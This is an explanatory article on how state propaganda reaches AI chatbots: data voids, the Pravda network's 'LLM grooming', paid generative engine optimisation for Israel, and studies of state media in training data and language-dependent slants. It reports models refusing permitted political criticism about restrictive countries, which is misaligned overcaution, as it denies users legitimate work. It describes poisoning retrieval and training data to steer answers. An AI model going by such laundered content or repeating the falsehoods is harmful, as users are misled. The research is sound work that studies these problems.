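Searching the web helps little with an invented story, because newspapers rarely write about things that did not happen. Dozens of newsrooms cover a real missile strike on a well-known building, but until a fact-checker notices an invented one, only its inventor and the people who copy it write about it. This creates a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how a laundered story's distinctive terms spread through fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web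 reinforce the falsehood. A user who has heard the story is likely to type in the same terms.

Sometimes reliable pages exist but the assistant can't open them. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. These publishers have good reason to refuse, since most AI companies don't pay them. State media want to reach as many people as possible, so they usually charge nothing and don't block AI systems.

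An assistant that retrieves a false page may cite it by linking to it, perhaps to debunk it. It may repeat the page's claim without challenging it, or endorse the claim by telling the user it is true. It may also present the claim as one view among several, which is false balance if the other pages are reliable and this one isn't. Studies of propaganda in AI answers differ in which of these responses they count, and headlines about the studies often don't distinguish between them.

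### Ten reports or one

Copying works because many reports look like strong evidence. Whether they are depends on how each writer came to make the claim. Suppose a report is one and a half times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5. Ten reporters who each found out separately multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times over:

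1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

A claim that started at odds of 1 to 10, about a 9% chance, ends at nearly 6 to 1, or 85%.

Now suppose one site wrote the report and nine others copied it automatically. Those nine would have copied it whether it was true or false, so their copies don't change the odds. All ten together multiply the odds by 1.5, which leaves the claim with a 13% chance of being true.

Even 1.5 may be too high for the first report. If a defence ministry would deny a massacre whether or not its troops had committed one, its denial is not evidence either way, so it also multiplies the odds by 1. Most real coverage lies in between. Ten articles that rest on three separate witnesses multiply the odds by about 3.4, again assuming 1.5 for each witness.

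An ordinary list of search results doesn't show which pages share an origin. The assistant has to infer this from bylines, dates and wording, and people who launder propaganda try to remove those clues.

### The Pravda network

The best-known copying operation is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing itself and only collects material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day. It averaged 18,000 articles for each false claim, according to an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. If someone treated those articles as independent reports, each raising the odds that the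 claim is true by a factor of 1.5, together they would raise the odds by a factor of more than 10^3,000.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It called this LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb it during training or cite it through search. In *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, from December 2025, the group's head told British MPs that Pravda links had also turned up among Wikipedia's references, so the network's stories can also reach answers through a more trusted source.

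There is good evidence that people in Moscow want their propaganda to influence AI answers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda there, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* quotes leaked documents that set the goal of building "an alternative information ecosystem". But paid propagandists have good reason to exaggerate the effects of their work to the people who fund it.

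The first widely quoted measurement came in March 2025 from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false narratives that the Pravda network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated these narratives 33% of the time. NewsGuard also sells AI developers a feed of known falsehoods, so an alarming figure is good for its business. That is a reason to want the full method published, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

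In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for publishing neither its full list of prompts nor its coding rules. They also argued that its prompts were obscure and that it had grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. For their own study, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and four of these used the link to support a falsehood.

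Copilot produced nearly all the links to the Pravda network, but Gemini supported false claims most often. It did so in 13.5% of its answers, which makes about 14 of the 21 wrong answers. At least 17 of the 21 did not rely on a Pravda link, so those errors must have had another cause, such as other websites, the training text or invention.

The links that did appear could still do harm. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a falsehood, about a third listed it among "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

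Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics that few sources cover. Three of their 13 prompts concerned broad, widely circulated claims that well-known media had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those prompts linked to Pravda. The other ten prompts concerned details that hardly anyone outside the network had written about, and about one in nine of those answers linked to Pravda. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its links should have appeared across all types of question.

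This is persuasive about what triggers the links, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Sites that copy everything will fill some data voids without targeting them, and a user who asks about one of those topics gets the same bad answer either way. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, similarly argues that the Harvard findings are compatible with NewsGuard's. The Harvard sample is also smaller than it looks, because 32 answers to the same prompt are not 32 independent tests.

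Later that year Alena Radina, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tried two of NewsGuard's prompts again. She reports that ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). But by then NewsGuard's audit had been in the news for eight months. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has seen chatbots correct themselves within days, often by citing Full Fact's articles, so old false claims are an easier test than new ones.

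### From Pravda to other Russian sources

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined a wider range of sources than the Pravda sites. Its analysts put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that the analysts attributed to the Russian state, such as RT, Sputnik or a site with links to Russian intelligence. Only two links in the study led to Pravda sites.

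The share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for slanted ones and 24% for what ISD called "malicious" ones, which asked for material to support a fixed opinion. One of these asked for examples of Ukrainian officials grabbing men off the street to conscript them, and another asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Such conscriptions and war crimes have happened, though Russian propaganda exaggerates them. An assistant should answer these questions from good sources, as it would if someone asked about Russian conscription or Russian war crimes. ISD measured where the assistants looked for evidence, but not how many of their answers were false.

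ISD also found a simple case of laundering. When asked about Ukrainian war crimes in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an obscure Azerbaijani website's repost of an English article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The repost appeared alongside properly verified sources. A filter that blocked RT's own web address would have missed it. According to the Odessa Journal, OpenAI responded to the study by saying it takes steps to keep ChatGPT from spreading false or misleading content.

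In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested AI models on claims from a single outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. It poses as a human rights organisation, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including the claim that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products, and put them to five models in English, German and French.

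Nilsson-Julien reports that 16.6% of the answers served the outlet's interests, because they treated its claims as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated them uncritically or endorsed them. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The 16.6% includes both false balance and outright endorsement, so it doesn't measure how often a model told users that the meat story was true. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least once, citing one of the foundation's articles as evidence.

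The study also shows how propagandists can exploit repetition. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that the foundation's material reached the models through 437 different links and calls this "synthetic laundering". The foundation's pages were dense with figures, rarely hedged, and cited chains of invented sources. Those features make a page look well researched to a model, so a careful reporter who hedges by writing "we could not confirm this" can be at a disadvantage.

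OpenAI replied that Demos had used a model that OpenAI had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant, which has its own reasoning and checks. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team to detect foreign influence operations. Google and xAI did not respond before publication. The objections from OpenAI and Mistral are fair, because Miller calls the models "frontier" even though GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 were small and about a year old. The results are better evidence about cheap models that other companies build into their products than about the assistants most people use.

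### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran the most useful test so far with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published it in August. The test covered current assistants with web access and falsehoods from three governments. NPR explained the coding rules and asked how people would have fared without AI.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR then checked whether each answer began by correcting the claim, included an accurate analysis of it, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did all three counted as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

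On average, the six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. In June, Russian shelling damaged a Ukrainian monastery that is a UNESCO World Heritage Site, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Every chatbot pointed out that the question rested on a false premise. Gemini added that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign meant to deflect blame. Many newsrooms had covered the shelling, so there was no data void, unlike with the invented overstayers in France.

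NPR also searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. A page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, so it could pass with one accurate link that a hurried reader would never open. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. State-aligned sites appeared in the chatbots' citations at roughly the same rate as in the search results, which suggests that the chatbots did better because of how they used the pages they found.

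The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the false narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the ones for which they appeared. People who search for an answer may therefore get a worse one than people who ask a chatbot, and they may not have chosen to use AI.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Rarity matters for estimating how many people are misled, but a question about a particular strike may be common the day after it. Microsoft said that its answers rely on search results and that it encourages users to check sources. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it. This helps anyone who asks those questions but doesn't show how Bing handles new ones. Meta described protections at every stage and said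 the work "will never be done".

OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, and Anthropic said it designs Claude to give accurate, balanced information and to note disputes. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Poor sources may have caused the errors, or the questions may have been hard ones with few good sources, which Claude would have answered incorrectly anyway.

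The test has limits. NewsGuard used only fifteen narratives, asked all the questions in English, and chose falsehoods it already knew about, none of which came from the United States, Israel or Ukraine.

### Why the rates differ

The studies seem to disagree about how much propaganda reaches users, but most of them did not count the same thing.

| Study | What the researchers asked about | What the figure counts | Share |
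|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false narratives from the Pravda network | Repeated the falsehood | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | Supported the falsehood | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same 13 prompts | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 neutral to hostile questions on Ukraine | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
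| FDD | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Cited a source that FDD considers state-aligned | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from a sanctioned outlet | Treated claims as legitimate, repeated or endorsed them | 16.6% |
| Huo | 15 false narratives from three governments | Failed to debunk fully | About 25% |

FDD's figure is the highest mainly because of which outlets it counts as state-aligned. It tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025 and counted Qatar's Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency alongside Pravda and China Daily. It left out the BBC, which it considers editorially independent despite its public funding. Al Jazeera alone appeared in answers to 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza. A state-aligned source is one that a government owns, funds or directs, openly or covertly, and Al Jazeera fits that definition. But it also had its own reporters in Gaza while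 Israel kept foreign journalists out, so an Al Jazeera link about an air strike there may lead to first-hand reporting, unlike a copied article on a Pravda site.

FDD, which strongly supports Israel, presents its results as a measure of propaganda that serves America's adversaries, although Turkey is in NATO and Qatar hosts a large American air base. It also faults ChatGPT for saying that Israel controlled more than half of Gaza, because the linked pages gave 70% and 81%. But those figures covered "no-go zones" and areas under displacement orders, which are not the same as territory under military control.

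The choice of questions affects the results almost as much. Researchers who pick obscure falsehoods will find more failures than those who pick famous ones, and neither group can say how often ordinary users ask about them. Prompts that presuppose a falsehood are harder for assistants to answer accurately than neutral ones. The products also keep changing, so a failure rate from early 2025 describes assistants that few people still use. It now seems uncommon for the main assistants to endorse propaganda outright, which agrees with Greene and Shapiro's much larger study. They cite state-aligned sources much more often, and some of those citations are justified.

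### Governments that pay to reach chatbots

Like Russia, Israel wants to shape what assistants retrieve. In September 2025 it hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms* put the original contract at $6 million, with at least 80% of the content aimed at young people on TikTok, YouTube and similar platforms. The firm also promised websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) later put the contract's value at $46.5 million. These sums also cover advertising and social media, and nobody has published the share spent on chatbots.

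Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Parscale's team built nine websites and a mock AI platform, then tested which pages the platform picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. Scott Stouffer, whose company did the technical work, says nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but clients can make their facts "eligible" for an answer. This is an ordinary commercial service called generative engine optimisation, which companies use to promote their products.

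The evidence that it works for Israel is mixed. Parscale's team claims success but has published no data, so its claims deserve the same doubt as Dougan's. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the team's sites, ChatGPT cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* also reports failing to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them. But when Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites first.

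In August 2026 a second contractor, Piro, launched the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank. It published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman, 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). The reports name no authors, and their titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* found that the reports often cite the Israeli army and foreign ministry, although the site claims that the research it cites is "peer-reviewed and academic". Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, says the firm puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited Hanover in tests by Politico, as reported by the Israeli technology news site CTech.

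Not all of Hanover's pages are false, and some contradict the Israeli government. A Hanover Institute study (2026) of popular videos about the conflict, included in a filing with the US Justice Department, criticises advocates on both sides for stating contested verdicts without attributing them to anyone. But a government paid for the selection of topics and facts, and a reader who sees only an assistant's summary won't know that.

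One Hanover report, quoted in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, says that six documents from five organisations accusing Israel of starving Gaza are "a count of assertions", because each organisation reached its conclusion by the same route. This objection to counting repeated claims is right if the five relied on one another or on the same few witnesses. But if they separately surveyed households, counted lorries at the crossings and examined hospital records, their findings support one another. An assistant has to check which is the case. It should also apply the same test to Hanover's 124 reports, which come from one contractor with one client.

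Unlike the Pravda network, Israel's contractors disclose their client. American law requires a notice on each site, and both firms have printed one at the foot of the page, but it can easily be lost when an assistant retrieves the page. When Drop Site asked assistants about the latest news from one of Parscale's sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. In October 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked six companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent company, about the Clock Tower X campaign and how they prevent such manipulation, but only TikTok replied.

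Western governments have also run covert propaganda operations. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University and the company Graphika exposed a network of fake accounts and sham news outlets that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East for years. Some of the outlets copied stories from broadcasters funded by the US government. An assistant that labelled RT as Russian state media but presented these outlets' stories as local journalism would be favouring one side.

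### Excluding, labelling or attributing

The simplest remedy is to exclude certain sites from an assistant's search results. The EU banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in March 2022 and has since banned many other Russian outlets. It is less clear what these bans require of an assistant that links to a banned outlet or summarises its articles, and ISD has asked the European Commission to clarify. ISD also wants AI companies to blacklist Russian state-attributed sources or, failing that, to label them clearly.

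Exclusion makes sense for sites that impersonate others, invent their sources or only copy. Users lose nothing when the Pravda network is excluded, because the original statements remain available elsewhere. Excluding every state outlet would remove information users need. Someone who asks how the Kremlin justifies an attack needs the Kremlin's words, and sometimes an official outlet reports an embarrassing fact that nobody else could confirm. A blacklist based on EU sanctions would also cover Russian outlets but not Israel's contractors, because sanctions are political decisions that don't hold every government's media to one standard. FDD proposes the milder step of labeling state-aligned outlets and ranking them lower, especially where independent sources exist.

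Labels keep the information available, but the assistant has to get them right. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and the Palestinian Authority's news agency, and named a Cuban agency that was not on the list. A maintained register of owners and funders would be more reliable than a model's memory. It should describe each site's relationship to a state, such as "funded by Qatar's government", "copies Russian state media" or "produced by a contractor for Israel", and not just mark the site as good or bad. The label should be in the sentence that uses the source, since few users open the links.

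A third approach is to cite state-aligned sources only for what a government says. An assistant could link to Russia's defence ministry for its denial that Russian troops fired on the monastery, but not as evidence about who did, because a denial that the ministry would issue whether or not they fired doesn't help settle the question. The rule works best for official statements and is too strict for outlets that do their own reporting. For those, the assistant should ask whether the outlet had someone on the scene and whether its government has a stake in the answer. Al Jazeera's footage from a Gaza hospital can be good evidence of damage there, but its account of Qatar's role in the peace talks should be attributed to the outlet.

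A sensible policy would therefore exclude impostors and automatic copiers, attribute official claims, and judge other state-aligned reporting by how the reporter learned what they report. But filling a data void also requires someone to publish reliable pages that assistants can read. Huo describes a working paper by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checkers can close a void once they notice it, and AI companies could pay newspapers for access to existing reporting.

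Until then, an assistant can tell the user what kind of evidence it found. When the researchers in NPR's test asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A similar answer about the soldiers in France would have said that the story appeared only on pro-Russian sites and that *Le Point* had published no such report.

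## How state media and the language of the question shape answers

Users can open the link when an assistant repeats a claim it found through search, but there may be no link when it answers from its training. TASS, the Russian state news agency, has reported testimony from residents of Bucha and Mariupol about torture by Ukrainian nationalists. The Ukrainian outlet Censor has reported that eyewitnesses described systematic killings in Bucha by the Russian army. Both accounts appear in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which presents 246,000 articles about the war. A model trained on such articles learns both accounts but does not reliably learn which outlet each came from.

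If the model repeats TASS's version as fact, without attribution, it launders propaganda, even if nobody meant it to. An official may write a statement only for newspaper readers at home. Other websites copy it, an AI company downloads the web in bulk, and the model learns the statement without the official's name. A user who would have distrusted the statement in a state newspaper then reads it as the assistant's own summary.

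### Tracing Chinese state media into the models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this route through six studies. The researchers chose China because its government writes scripts that newspapers must print, which makes the text recognisable when it appears elsewhere. They gathered about 530,000 scripted articles and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for copies in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, and counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

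The researchers found 3.1 million matching pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Their Good Authority article for general readers, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares copies of state news found anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so an AI company couldn't solve the problem by excluding those sites.

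OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked for the rest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on some state media, though the test doesn't show that this changed their answers.

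To test whether state media in training data could shape a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China, in Chinese, were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, against the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer rejected that label and described China as a "people's democracy", while the answer from the version trained on as many ordinary web pages still described it as an autocracy.

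This experiment shows that state media can influence a model's answers, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the training text. But Llama 2 was trained on the propaganda last, and the last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of other words. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much state media has influenced ChatGPT or Claude.

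The researchers could vary only the question when they tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75% of the time, against 53% for questions about other subjects. When an AI model was the judge, the figure was 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked. Several models' answers to Chinese questions were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which could affect what someone is told when they ask about Ukraine in Chinese.

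The language of the question caused these differences, but the comparison can't show that state media was the reason, because Chinese people writing without government direction may also write more favorably about China than foreigners do.

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in its own language instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The researchers found no similar pattern when the same languages were used to ask about the United States or China. The 70% requirement also limits what the study can show about current wars, because it includes Ukraine and Israel but excludes Russia, Iran, the United States and all the Arabic-speaking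 countries.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but reasonably argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) goes further and tells readers to expect chatbots to parrot propaganda. But the comparisons measured which of two answers was more favourable to a government, not whether either was false.

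The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since retired them, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. In the *Model Audit*, all nine models tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The link with press freedom also held in the *Cross-National Audit*. In *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models completed more of the state-media phrases than the old ones had. Part of that increase may come from the method, since the newer models could write longer replies and a match anywhere in the reply counted.

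### How later training adds a slant

A national slant may come not only from training text but also from the later stage of training, in which a company teaches a model how to answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after that stage. They gave the models short invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, with different pairs of countries filled in, and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

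Six of the seven raw models showed little preference for any country. After the later training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction one might expect from their makers' home countries. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most, going from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, moved against China when asked in English.

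This is good evidence against blaming training text alone, but the text may still contribute. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a raw model may have leanings that a forced choice between A and B fails to bring out. In their figures, all seven raw models leaned at least slightly further towards China in Chinese than in English, which fits Waight and colleagues' account. The models were also small, and only Qwen ended up strongly in favour of China. If both the training text and the later training matter, a company that removed every state newspaper from its training data would still need to check what its own graders had taught the model about other countries.

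### Different death tolls for the same airstrike

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested whether the language of a question changes the facts people receive about a war. They picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from an academic database of violent events. One was the strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza on 21 August 2014. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

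The death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 percentage points. Steinert and Kazenwadel measured each gap as a percentage of the average of the two figures, so if the Arabic answer was ten deaths, the Hebrew answer would typically be about seven.

The model denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, in 50 Hebrew answers but only seven Arabic ones, and in 52 Turkish answers but no Kurdish ones. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, it often described a 2021 event instead, in which the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

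When the researchers asked what had happened in each strike, the Arabic answers also mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

Where Steinert and Kazenwadel could find Arabic news reports of a strike, the reported death tolls matched the database, but GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew. For small strikes, the model had apparently given the tolls of deadlier, better-known ones or the total for a whole campaign. Arabic text probably contains more about the deadliest strikes, which would explain why the Arabic figures were further off. The inflated Arabic figures deserve criticism, as do the Hebrew denials.

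The Turkish denials may have a simpler cause, which is that models had few Turkish reports of the deaths to learn from. The researchers searched Turkish news and found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes. That toll was one death, while the database listed five.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and it answered these questions without searching the web. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller check of ten strikes from each conflict, though it gave exact figures less often. Web search should help with widely reported strikes. But if an assistant searches only in Turkish for a strike that Turkish papers ignored, it may find no reports and conclude that the strike didn't happen.

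### Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin's study of September 2026 used much newer models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and still found that the language of the question affects the answers. However, most of its twenty statements call for judgement, such as the claims that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and that Western sanctions are a justified response to the war. In all 112 languages, including Russian, the models agreed more with Ukraine's side than with Russia's.

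The models also leaned further towards Ukraine in the languages of countries that had given it more aid relative to the size of their economies. The correlation was 0.71 across 41 donors, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The models leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people like Russia (0.57 across 35 countries), and in those of countries whose governments gave Ukraine less support in UN votes (0.38 across 183).

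Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may explain this. People in countries friendlier to Russia may also write more favorably about it without anyone directing them. The correlations can't separate the two explanations, and both could be true, since propaganda affects public opinion.

In one of the two studies of war, GPT-3.5 gave Hebrew and Arabic speakers incompatible answers about the same strike. In the other, Chupilkin's models took the same side in Russian and Ukrainian, but less strongly in Russian. An assistant would do better not to take a side in either language on a question such as whether sanctions are justified. It should be equally definite in both languages about who invaded. In Policy Genome's audit, how definite Alice and DeepSeek were about this varied with the language.

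Telling a model to be neutral doesn't remove the effect of language. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, but none about a war. They then measured where each neutral passage fell between the supporting and opposing ones. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between answers to differently worded prompts in the same language, so a single pair of screenshots in Russian and Ukrainian is weak evidence that language changed the answer.

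### What may change between languages

An assistant should give the same account of a war in every language, even if each public has its own view of it. The language of a question doesn't reliably show which side a user supports. Many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, and most of Israel's Arab citizens also know Hebrew. A woman in Kharkiv who asks in Russian who shelled her street should get the same answer as a neighbour who asks in Ukrainian. A man in Moscow who supports the invasion should get that answer too, because his opinion doesn't change who fired.

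Other differences are harmless or even helpful. A Hebrew speaker may need an explanation of how Gaza's health ministry works, and an Arabic speaker may need one of how Israel's army reserves work. Differences in style are also harmless if the factual claims stay the same. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models wrote in a more relationship-focused way in Chinese and a more analytical way in English.

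| Part of the answer | What may differ | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Place names | The usual name in each language | Which place it is, and whose territory it is in law |
| Background | How much the reader needs explained | Facts that change the meaning of the event |
| Rumours | Which false story the answer corrects | The finding |
| Sources | Links in a language the user reads | Who first made the claim, and how they knew |
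| Deaths | Nothing of substance | The figure, its date, who counted, and how certain it is |
| Responsibility | Nothing of substance | Who did it, and how strong the evidence is |

Emphasis is harder to judge, because two answers can leave different impressions even if every sentence in them is true. Suppose an Israeli strike killed a Hamas commander and a family in the flat next door. An answer in Arabic that mentioned only the family would mislead, and so would an answer in Hebrew that mentioned only the commander. Answers in both languages should mention the commander and the family, in either order.

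Researchers can test an assistant's consistency across languages as follows:

1. Ask the question in each side's language and in at least one other, with several wordings and several repetitions.
2. Translate all the answers into one language and hide from the graders which language each came from.
3. List what each answer claims about what happened, who did it, how many died, who counted them and how certain this is.
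4. Compare the lists with one another, and then with the evidence.

Answers need to be compared with the evidence because an assistant can be consistently wrong across languages. In the *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers differed only slightly because its English answers already praised China's political system. The *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language.

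### Is English a neutral baseline?

Much of this research uses English as the standard of comparison, but critics can fairly object that English text carries governments' framing too. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up about 42% of a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a web archive that many training datasets draw on, followed by Russian at 6.5%. Much of the archive is thought to come from the United States.

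The American press has sometimes adopted its government's vocabulary without any censor requiring it. Leading American newspapers had long described waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, as torture. They mostly stopped after the US government used it on prisoners and denied that it was torture. A model trained on their later articles would have learned the euphemisms that replaced the word.

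Models also seem to favor the countries where their makers are based. Loaiza (2025) found that six models generally underrated press freedom around the world, but five of them rated press freedom in their home countries higher than this pattern would predict.

Restrictive governments can also influence what Western models write for users in other countries. In tests run from Australia, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models for political material criticising various leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Two of the ten models refused no requests.

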